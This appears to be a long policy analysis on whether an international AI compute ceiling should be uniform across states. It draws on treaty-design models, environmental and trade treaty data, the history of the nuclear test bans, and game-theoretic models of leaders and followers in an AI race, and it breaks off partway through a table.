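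| State 5 | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

With State 5 in the treaty, states 2, 3 and 4 cut their pollution by 89% instead of 67%, so the broader treaty is also deeper. State 5's cut benefits them so much that State 1 can ask them for larger cuts in return, and State 1 keeps a little of the gain by polluting slightly more.

State 5 would do even better if the others signed without it. Its loss would then be 0.55, compared with 0.74 inside the treaty and 4 with no treaty. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that nothing takes effect until every invited state accepts, which he admits is a limitation. Most treaties can take effect without some of the relevant states, so a reluctant one can stay out and still benefit from the others' restraint.

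A stricter common limit can keep a member that a looser one would lose, provided that member cares enough about what the others do. In this example, if the only alternative were no treaty, State 5 would refuse a ceiling of 1.5, because it would have to cut its pollution while the others carried on at 1. But it would accept a ceiling of 0.5, because the other four would then have to halve their pollution, and State 5 would gain more from that than it would lose by making its own cut.

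### How much a looser limit buys

A state that cares less about other states' levels is harder to bring into an agreement. Suppose two states prefer levels of 2 and 10, and w, the weight each puts on the other's level, is 0.1 instead of Gilligan's 1. Without a deal, State 1 loses 0.1 × 10² = 10 from State 2's level, and State 2 loses 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 from State 1's.

State 2 will reject every common ceiling that binds it. A ceiling between 2 and 10 would force State 2 to cut its level while State 1 changed nothing. A ceiling below 2 would force State 1 to cut too, but State 2 would gain at most 0.4 from State 1's cut and lose more than 64 from its own cut of more than 8.

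Separate limits of 1.5 for State 1 and 9.6 for State 2 work better:

| | State 1's loss | State 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 0.4 |
| Levels of 1.5 and 9.6 | 0.5² + 0.1 × 9.6² ≈ 9.47 | 0.4² + 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.385 |

Both states gain, so both have a reason to sign. But State 1 has cut its level by a quarter and State 2 by only 4%. Even if State 1 stopped the activity, State 2 would not agree to go below about 9.4, because it minds State 1's pollution so little.

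If a pollutant does harm in proportion to its amount, a 4% cut is still useful. But if the activity becomes dangerous at a level of 5, State 2's consent to the treaty does not make anyone safe. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it set the most reluctant government's limit just below what that government already planned to do, because the agreement would then hardly restrain it, even though it counted as a member.

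### What environmental treaties show

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets or aid for members. Then they counted how many states had ratified it by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open and what kind of problem it dealt with.

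| Feature | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more | Yes |
| Aid for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |
| Use of an existing secretariat | 16% fewer | No |

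Targets seem to deter states from ratifying, but aid can more than offset this. In this model the effects multiply, so a treaty with both targets and aid for all members would get about a quarter more ratifications than one with neither. The ozone treaty, which combines targets, enforcement and aid, had 164 ratifications in the data.

The 648% figure is too large to attribute to money alone. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that treaties that need developing countries' participation are more likely to offer them aid. Such treaties would probably attract more members even without it. The model's predictions are also far off for some important cases, such as the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109 ratifications when the model predicted 64.

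Two of the same researchers later reached a less encouraging result. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) tracked about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. It classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24% lower than for a soft one. If a country had a steady 1% chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty, its chance of joining within twenty years would be about 18%, compared with about 14% for a hard treaty.

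The two studies differ on dispute settlement. The first associates it with more ratifications, while the second includes it in the hardness that deters countries from ratifying. They also measure different things, since one counts total ratifications and the other examines each country's yearly decision to join, controlling for its circumstances and how many others have already joined. Both still suggest that stricter agreements attract fewer members, though not enormously fewer.

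Spilker and Koubi also found that their result did not depend on treaties that set different obligations for some states, such as easier targets for developing countries. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes that differentiation will solve the problem, although they did not test whether being hard reduces membership less when a treaty is differentiated. Castro came closer to testing this with the regressions described two sections earlier, but the estimated rise in membership was too uncertain to rely on.

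### What a count of ratifications misses

Bernauer and colleagues recorded whether a treaty had a numerical target, but not how strict the target was. A target that every state had already met would count the same as one that forced factories to close. Their 30% figure therefore measures how having any numerical target affects membership, and is only weak evidence of how many members a treaty would lose by lowering a ceiling from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24.

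Negotiators also weaken treaties to make them acceptable, and abandon some altogether, before any parliament votes. Ratification data include only the treaties that survived this process, so Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much targets deter states. They also concede that the trade-off may exist during bargaining even if it is hard to see afterwards.

Counting ratifications also gives every country the same weight. The Kyoto Protocol's 109 ratifications did not include the United States, then the world's largest emitter. An AI treaty with 150 members could easily leave out the two or three states with enough chips to matter, yet it would count as a success in a statistical study of this kind.

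The finding that monitoring does not deter states is the hardest to apply to AI, because Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that the monitoring in most environmental treaties is too weak for any state to object to. A government that sends an annual report on its wetlands might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres.

### What happens as members join

Gilligan's result concerns the moment when states make a treaty. Downs and colleagues were also interested in how a treaty develops, and the best evidence on that comes from trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) asked whether the GATT and the WTO each did less to increase trade between members as its membership grew.

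One study compared imports between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012, separating the effect of shared GATT or WTO membership from lasting features of each pair and yearly changes in each country. The GATT raised trade between its members by about 20% when it had ten members, but the effect was no longer detectable by the mid-1960s, when it had roughly 60. The WTO raised trade by nearly 50% when it started with about 98 members, but this effect was also undetectable by 2005, when membership was approaching 148.

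The result is firmer for the WTO than for the GATT. When Bearce and colleagues used a stricter method that keeps pairs of countries with little or no trade, they found no sign that the GATT had increased trade, whatever the size of its membership, so new members had no effect to dilute. The WTO's effect on trade still faded as its membership grew. But its membership mostly rose from year to year, so it is hard to separate the effect of its size from that of its age. Governments may also have made the easiest cuts to trade barriers first, which could explain some of the fading.

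Neither the GATT nor the WTO made all its members charge the same tariffs. Gilligan uses the GATT as an example of an agreement that began with a broad membership and no debate about depth, and India was an early member though it was very protectionist. So if growth in membership did weaken them, identical limits were not the reason. Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Members also found new ways to restrict imports after cutting tariffs, and each could block rules against these restrictions. The WTO ended the losing country's veto over rulings, but its members negotiated from 2001 to 2015 without completing their first general round of trade talks.

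Requiring consensus would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement than for the GATT, because a compute ceiling would need revising so often. Giving a reluctant state its own limit may persuade it to sign without immediately weakening anyone else's limit, but if that state had a veto, it could later weaken everyone's limit by blocking revisions. Negotiators who want a broad membership should therefore worry more about how many states can block a change than about how many join.

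### When the largest project decides the harm

In Gilligan's model, states suffer from total pollution, so each cut helps every state a little. The danger from superintelligence may instead depend mainly on the largest training run anywhere, as in the weakest-link argument for a uniform limit, and that would change what states can offer one another.

In the two-state example, State 1 persuaded State 2 to cut its level by lowering its own from 2 to 1.5. If only the largest level matters, State 1's cut does not benefit State 2, because State 2's own level is the largest. State 1 then has nothing to offer in exchange, so the two states make no deal.

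A common ceiling can work better here. Suppose two states both prefer a level of 10. Each state's loss is the square of the difference between its own level and 10, plus the square of the highest level in the world.

| | Loss to each of the two states |
|---|---|
| No treaty, both at 10 | 100 |
| One cuts to 5 alone | 125 for the state that cuts, 100 for the other |
| Both accept a ceiling of 5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
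| Both accept 5, and a third state has a limit of 8 | 25 + 64 = 89 |
| All three have a limit of 8 | 4 + 64 = 68 |

Each state is willing to cut only if the other does too. If a reluctant third state then gets a looser limit of 8 and uses all of it, the first two would do better by moving from 5 to 8 as well. The third state has then made the whole treaty shallower, as Downs and colleagues feared, even though the treaty allows different limits.

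The conclusion assumes that only the largest level matters and that both states fear the activity. If each large project adds a chance of disaster, harm builds up across states again, and Gilligan's argument regains much of its force. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see a low ceiling as a pure loss. A later section uses race models to examine what rivals do in that position.

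### Limits that have to match

Gilligan accepts that some agreements need a single policy. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, so a member that wants more inflation affects all the others. European governments worried about this when they planned the euro, and they set entry conditions on deficits and inflation that delayed some countries' entry. The European Community's common external tariff was similar. It forced some members to raise their tariffs, and the United States retaliated over the tariff on frozen chicken.

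Technical reasons like these do not require a limit on training runs to be identical for every member. Verification is a stronger reason for a common limit, because inspectors enforcing several limits also have to establish whose run they are measuring. This could be very difficult, since companies train models for foreign customers in rented data centres.

Different limits can also reward governments for exaggerating. In Gilligan's five-state treaty, State 5 cuts by a third while three of the others cut by 89%, because State 5 wants to pollute more. Gilligan assumes that the states know one another's preferences, so none of them can bluff. In practice, a government that expects a softer limit if it looks reluctant will try to look reluctant. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, cite Harstad's argument that treating every state the same spares negotiators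 posturing and delay, because no state's terms depend on what it reveals.

### Paying for a common ceiling

A treaty can keep one limit and compensate the states that find it hardest to accept. In the earlier example, State 1 prefers a level of 2, State 2 prefers 10, and harm adds up. Under a common ceiling of 9, State 2 loses 1 and State 1 gains 0.1 × (10² − 9²) = 1.9. Any payment from State 1 to State 2 between 1 and 1.9 leaves both better off, if both value payments on the same scale as their losses. State 2's level then falls to 9, compared with 9.6 under separate limits without a payment.

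There is also a limit to how strict a ceiling payments can secure, and it depends heavily on how much the paying state minds the other state's level. Below a ceiling of about 8.2, State 2 would lose more than State 1 gained, so State 1 would not pay enough to compensate it. But if State 1 minded State 2's level ten times as much (w = 1), it would gain 96 from a common ceiling of 2, and State 2 would lose only 64.

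With many members, uniform payments become wasteful. Thompson and Verdier point out that a treaty offering everyone the same terms has to pay every member what the most reluctant one demands. Suppose ten states would each join for a payment of 1 and an eleventh for 10. Equal payments cost 110, while individual payments cost only 20. Individual deals take more work, though, since negotiators have to draft and monitor each one. If every deal costs T to negotiate and maintain, the choices are:

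| | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One deal with equal payments | 110 + T |
| Eleven separate deals | 20 + 11T |
| One deal for the ten, and another for the eleventh | 20 + 2T |

The mixed arrangement is cheapest unless T is above 90. Thompson and Verdier expect this arrangement where most states can comply cheaply and a few can comply only at great expense. Their example is the nuclear non-proliferation system, which combines a general treaty with separate American security guarantees. They also expect founders to leave out states that cost too much to attract, which would be a poor choice if those states have the largest projects.

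They warn that obligations common to all members tend to be shallow, because a stricter common rule raises the compensation the most reluctant member demands, and therefore what everyone must receive. An AI ceiling might partly avoid this, because most countries could accept even a low one in return for modest help. The few governments with the chips to exceed it would demand more, but the treaty could compensate them separately while holding them to the same ceiling.

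## How the level of the limit shaped the nuclear test bans

The statistics in the previous section compare treaties about different problems, which makes the effects of a treaty's strictness hard to separate from those of its subject. Nuclear testing allows a closer comparison because three treaties have restricted it at three different levels, each with a uniform threshold for its parties.

| | 1963 | 1974 | 1996 |
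|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Any nuclear explosion |
| Who joined | More than 120 states, but not France or China | The United States and the Soviet Union | 188 signatories, of which 179 have ratified |
| From signature to entry into force | 66 days | 16 years and 5 months | Still not in force after 30 years |
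| Later tests | About 1,450 from 1964 onwards, by all states | 489 by the two parties from 1977, the cap's first full year | 10, all by states that have not signed |

(The usual tally counts several explosions set off together as one test.)

### 1963: leaving out what was hard to check

*30 years later* (2026), by the doctors' movement against nuclear weapons IPPNW, traces the 1963 treaty to protests about the effects of testing on health and the environment. Tests in the air were also easy to detect, because they scattered radioactive debris that aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground test produced mostly seismic waves, and in the 1950s scientists often could not tell a small test from an earthquake.

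In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, a limit chosen to match what instruments could identify. American scientists then equated that magnitude with roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union wanted to add a moratorium on smaller tests. The talks collapsed that May, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

The two governments then discussed banning all tests and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. The United States and Britain first asked for up to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then 8 to 10, and finally seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. He regarded inspectors as potential spies and believed American officials had hinted that three would be enough. President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The two sides did not agree on a number, for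 reasons that had more to do with politics than seismology.

In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and finished the text in less than two weeks. The treaty required no inspectors, and only its three original parties had to ratify it before it took effect. China, which would conduct its first test a year later, denounced it as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers. France and China later conducted more than sixty tests in the atmosphere, the last in 1980.

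The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. Together they had conducted 568 tests by the end of 1963 and conducted another 1,177 afterwards. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of new weapons. It may have delayed a full ban, since much of the public lost interest in testing once the fallout declined.

### 1974: what does 150 kilotons look like?

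The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped the yield of tests at about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but the cap took effect only in March 1976. The United States used the delay to conduct several tests above the limit. The Soviet Union averaged 17 tests a year in the decade before 1974 and 18 or 19 a year between 1977 and 1990. American testing fell by more than half, but mostly before the treaty. The cap prevented full-yield tests of the largest warheads but otherwise let both programmes continue.

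Verification meant working out an explosion's yield from the size of its seismic waves. Seismologists use a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, while a and b depend on the rock. Hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is older and colder, so waves pass through it more easily. Seismologists later estimated a and b at about 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for Kazakhstan.

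On those figures, a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test had a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 460 kilotons and report a serious violation. The Reagan administration did accuse the Soviet Union of likely violations. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of specialist articles, describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

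In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. One method used a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushed at a speed that depended on the yield. A new protocol in 1990 added two verification thresholds below the cap. Each side gained the right to inspect tests planned above 35 kilotons and to directly measure the yield of those planned above 50. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none. It entered into force in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test, although both governments had said they would respect the cap from 1976 on.

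Whether a limit is uniform also depends on its unit. The magnitude 4.75 limit proposed in 1960 would have allowed tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, according to the later formulas. A FLOP ceiling has a similar weakness, because developers with better algorithms can train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

### 1996: zero

When talks on a full ban began in Geneva in 1994, the nuclear powers wanted to allow very small tests but disagreed about the limit. By most accounts, the United States favoured the equivalent of about 2 kg of TNT, Russia around ten tonnes, and France hundreds of tonnes. States without nuclear weapons opposed any such exemption. In August 1995 France and the United States both backed a limit of zero, and the other nuclear powers eventually followed. Zero, the strictest limit, was easier to agree on than a small positive number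 because each possible number suited a different weapons programme.

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without specifying a yield in tonnes (reproduced in NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Rusten explains in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026) that the negotiators understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction.

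In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes k others to split on average, so one split leads to an average of kⁿ splits in the nth round. By the 100th round, that number is about 0.00003 if k is 0.9, so the reaction dies out, but nearly 14,000 if k is 1.1. The treaty allows "subcritical" experiments, in which k stays below 1, even though they release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The name "zero yield" is therefore slightly misleading, but the limit has a clear basis in physics, unlike any FLOP threshold.

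The limit is much harder to monitor than to define. The treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, runs a network that monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles. CTBTO (2026) reported in February that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified and that the network could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. That threshold is a three-hundredth of the yield the 1974 treaty allowed. The network detected all six North Korean tests, according to another CTBTO statement that month.

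Below 500 tonnes, the treaty relies partly on short-notice inspections, which 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Real inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force.

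### Forty-four vetoes

The 1996 treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, explains that these states had research or power reactors during the talks. Several governments, including Britain, China and Russia, wanted to ensure that the treaty would bind India, Pakistan and Israel as well as themselves.

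India objected to a rule that pressured it to join and to the treaty's lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

Nine of the 44 have not ratified:

| Signed but not ratified | Not signed |
|---|---|
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

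Any one of the 44 listed states can keep the treaty out of force. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. But their decisions depend on one another, as China has waited for the United States and Pakistan for India. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and no listed state has ratified since Indonesia in 2012, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). States outside the list have kept joining. Tonga's ratification, which The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August, completed ratification in the Pacific region.

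The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by only 65 states, which could be any states, and the same 180-day wait. Under that rule, the test ban treaty could have entered into force in March 2001, because it received its 65th ratification in September 2000. Inspectors would then have had the right to visit the test site of Russia, which had ratified, but not those of the United States and China, which had not. The 44-state rule guarantees that the treaty will bind the states that matter most if it ever takes effect. Until then, even states that have ratified it cannot use it to inspect one another.

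### The moratorium under strain

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Rusten reports that Russian officials said the withdrawal was needed to "maintain parity" with the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia kept its signature and promised not to test unless the United States did.

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis". Within days his energy secretary said the tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin nonetheless asked for options, and Meduza's *Russian defense minister proposes preparations for full scale nuclear tests* (2025) reported a proposal to start preparing the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya immediately. That autumn the United States cast the only vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty,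 which it had never opposed before. The resolution passed with 168 votes in favor and three abstentions.

The dispute over zero yield is about both what states are doing and what they should be allowed to do in response. American intelligence has suspected for years that Russia carries out tiny supercritical tests, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling*. On 6 February 2026, a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at or near its Lop Nur test site, and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation groundless and an excuse for American testing. If "equal basis" means doing what Russia and China are alleged to do, the United States could claim to be restoring equality while exceeding the zero-yield limit itself.

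The CTBTO network recorded two very small tremors, twelve seconds apart, at the time of the alleged Chinese test. They were far below its 500-tonne level, so it could not determine their cause. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the country's ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's first statement, that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That statement does not rule out a test, because an explosion that small might not have been identifiable. Norwegian seismologists found a pattern in the tremors that fits an explosion, but they could not confirm the accusation because an earthquake can produce such a pattern too.

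DiNanno also alleged that China used "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 US National Academies study that estimated decoupling in rock reduces apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion could look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. But a state planning this cannot be sure how well the cavity will work, and stations that already have recordings from a test site can sometimes detect explosions there of only a few tonnes.

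Such small tests have limited uses. According to the same study, explosions below 100 tonnes can help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs, while those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help improve more advanced warheads. This makes a ban with imperfect monitoring easier for the nuclear powers to accept, because a country that cheats undetected learns only a limited amount.

By December 2026 no nuclear power had openly resumed testing. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), an October speech, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations. That month, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing Beijing to allow reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Rusten suggests that visitors could use neutron detectors to check whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining reaction.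 That would address the zero-yield dispute without waiting for all 44 ratifications. The United States is also trying to improve remote detection. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

### Did the level make the difference?

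The 1963 and 1996 treaties fit the idea that laxer limits are easier to agree on but change behavior less. The 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests, took effect in two months, but the testing race continued underground. The 1996 treaty, which bans all nuclear tests, has never taken effect, but none of its signatories has openly tested since signing.

The 1974 treaty fits less well, because it had only two parties and a generous cap yet took sixteen years to enter into force. The delay was partly because of the cap's level. Under a ban on tests in the air, an inspector only has to show that a test happened there, but under a 150-kiloton cap the parties must agree on how large each explosion was. A moderate limit can therefore be harder to verify than a stricter one. Both governments still said they would observe the cap while they argued over verification, so the 1996 treaty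 is not the only one that states have followed before it was in force.

As the level of the limit changed between 1963 and 1996, seismology also improved greatly and the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before formal talks on the full ban had begun, so the 1996 treaty cannot have caused either decision. Signing a treaty creates a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, but India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998 even though they never signed this one.

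Testing also became less necessary. American energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country does not need nuclear explosions to maintain its weapons. Much of that maintenance relies on computer simulations and subcritical experiments, and the United States also has data from more than a thousand past tests. The ban preserves this knowledge advantage, much as an AI ceiling that exempted existing models would preserve the leader's advantage.

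France and China provide better evidence that the treaty itself mattered. Both hurried to finish a series of tests during the negotiations, and both stopped in 1996. China had conducted only 45 tests, and Rusten thinks it would gain more than the United States or Russia if testing resumed. According to Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025), both Russia and China would benefit more than the United States. China has had a growing arsenal and a technical reason to test, but has not tested openly for thirty years. If the American accusation is true, China broke the ban, but at a yield low enough to hide.

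## Would the leader and the follower in a technology race accept the same limit?

If two rivals halt at the same moment, the leader gives up the chance to turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and the follower gives up the chance to catch up. If they instead agree on a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower can still catch up.

Some critics think the question doesn't matter because no state would stop. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that halting would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion pursuing superintelligence. This is an argument against one side stopping alone, whereas several recent models cover the case in which both sides can stop. They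 reach different conclusions about which side would need more persuading.

### The follower's temptation to cheat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. (Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement.) If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

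C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (its chance of losing) − 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 | The unknown |
| W | Winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; losing safely is worth 1 − W | 1, so the loser gets nothing |
| s | Chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe; a winner who paused always does | 0.85 |
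| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.1 |
| B | Boost from racing while the rival pauses, equal to (1 − s) / σ | 1.5 |

The chance of losing is a state's chance when both states make the same choice. It depends on Δ, the leader's advantage in capability, and the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). In this model, pausing means taking every precaution, and one of the states still eventually wins.

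If the leader has a 30% chance of losing and the follower has a 70% chance, the formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.3 − 1, or about 0.55, for the leader and about 2.63 for the follower.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause or both race | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of winning if it races alone | 91% | 66% |
| Smallest C at which it pauses if the rival pauses | 0.55 | 2.63 |
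| Smallest C at which it pauses even if the rival races | 4.9 | 12.8 |

To accept the same limit, the follower must fear catastrophe much more than the leader does, because racing alone more than doubles the follower's chance of winning. With these values, a C of 2.63 means that the gap between losing and catastrophe is 2.63 times the gap between winning and losing.

If C is below 2.63, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. Between 2.63 and 4.9, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 4.9, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too.

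A larger lead can make things worse. A leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses once C passes 0.97, even if the follower keeps racing, but the follower doesn't join the pause until C passes 3.66. Between those values, the follower uses the leader's pause to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but we can't infer from them what value of C either government would use. The model also gives both states the same C, although a follower that thinks the danger is exaggerated would have a lower one and would be especially hard to hold to a pause.

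The winner's advantage, W, may be easier to change than beliefs about catastrophe. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, the leader's threshold falls to about 0.09 and the follower's to about 1.5. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make the same limit easier for both to accept.

### The leader's reluctance to sign

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, expect the leader to be the reluctant one. They study AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip has computed, or stop it from doing forbidden work. Their appendix compares an agreement worth 1 to each side with a race in which losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state prefers the agreement if

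G × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here G is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the state's chance of winning if it doesn't. In their example, G is 1.5 and d is 10%. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the agreement offers. The follower would get only 0.27 from racing, so it would sign.

The leader would change its mind if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader. In this example, the concessions would have to be worth at least 8% of what the agreement already gives the leader. The follower could accept a higher ceiling for the leader, which would end the uniform limit, or offer a deal on another issue, which would keep it.

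The follower's eagerness comes partly from the model's assumption that losing to a rival is no better than a nuclear war or a takeover by AI. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat to destruction, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than it is in their results.

The two papers differ mainly in what they think an agreement does to the gap. Roussel and colleagues let the leader keep its odds after a pause, while Aarne and Petrie assume a very equal agreement. Putting both assumptions into Roussel and colleagues' model, with C at 1 and the other values as before, gives these payoffs:

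| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Both pause, and the leader keeps its 70% chance | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Both pause, and the odds become even | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone while the other pauses | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Both states prefer either kind of pause to a mutual race. But only the follower gains by cheating on a pause that preserves the leader's odds (0.46 against 0.30), and only the leader gains by cheating on one that makes the odds even (0.64 against 0.50). The leader would also refuse an even pause if it estimated C to be below about 0.63, because it would then expect more from racing.

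So which side is reluctant depends on how the limit is designed. If a halt freezes the gap, inspectors must be able to detect cheating by the follower. If a ceiling lets the follower catch up, the leader needs an incentive to agree, and inspectors must be able to detect cheating by the leader afterwards.

### Followers that take risks because they are behind

A follower can also be dangerous with the technology it already has. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask under what conditions a state deploys a technology before learning to control it.

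In their model, two states advance by chance through three levels of technical knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster. An older version is safer because the state has had time to understand it, and a state at the third level can no longer cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 to both sides, and losing −e, where e measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1. Every state would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster.

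The follower has a particular problem. At the lowest level, its only usable version is also its newest, so deploying it carries the full risk. Once it catches up with the leader, it can deploy something equally capable at a lower risk. Whether catching up makes the world safer then depends on enmity and on how well the crude version works:

| Enmity × effectiveness of the crude version | What the follower does | Effect if it catches up |
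|---|---|---|
| Very low | Waits until the technology is safe | No risk either way |
| Moderate | Waits until it has caught up | Risk rises |
| High | Deploys the crude version | Risk falls |

Nobody deploys early in the lowest range, where enmity multiplied by the crude version's chance of ending the race in any period is at most twice the risk of deploying an older version. If that risk is 1% and the chance of ending the race is 12%, this range covers enmity below about 0.17. Stafford and colleagues prove the pattern only for certain ranges of risk and speeds of progress, though their numerical tests suggest it holds more widely.

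For bitter rivals, this is a reason not to freeze the gap between leader and follower. A halt on training would keep a capable follower behind without stopping it from deploying the models it already has. An equal limit would also have to cover risky uses of existing models, or let the follower acquire the leader's knowledge of how to use them safely. For milder rivals the advice is the opposite, because keeping the follower behind also keeps it cautious.

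Sharing safety knowledge can also do harm in this model. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back until it has caught up. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the follower would no longer wait.

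### A limit that rises with safety

Negotiators could also let the limit rise as safety research advances. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop. The safe level of capability rises steadily at a fraction g of the maximum speed of development. While the more advanced company is above the safe level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

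Fudenberg and Koh look for behaviour that neither company would want to abandon. In the cooperative pattern, the follower develops at full speed while the leader slows down or stops. Once they are level and safety has caught up, both advance exactly as fast as the safe level rises. The companies thus reach a common limit without a treaty, but only after the leader has given up its lead.

Two cutoffs determine whether this works. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and h the danger of a race that starts from the safe level, expressed as a constant disaster rate.

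| Danger of racing | Patterns that can last | Range with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
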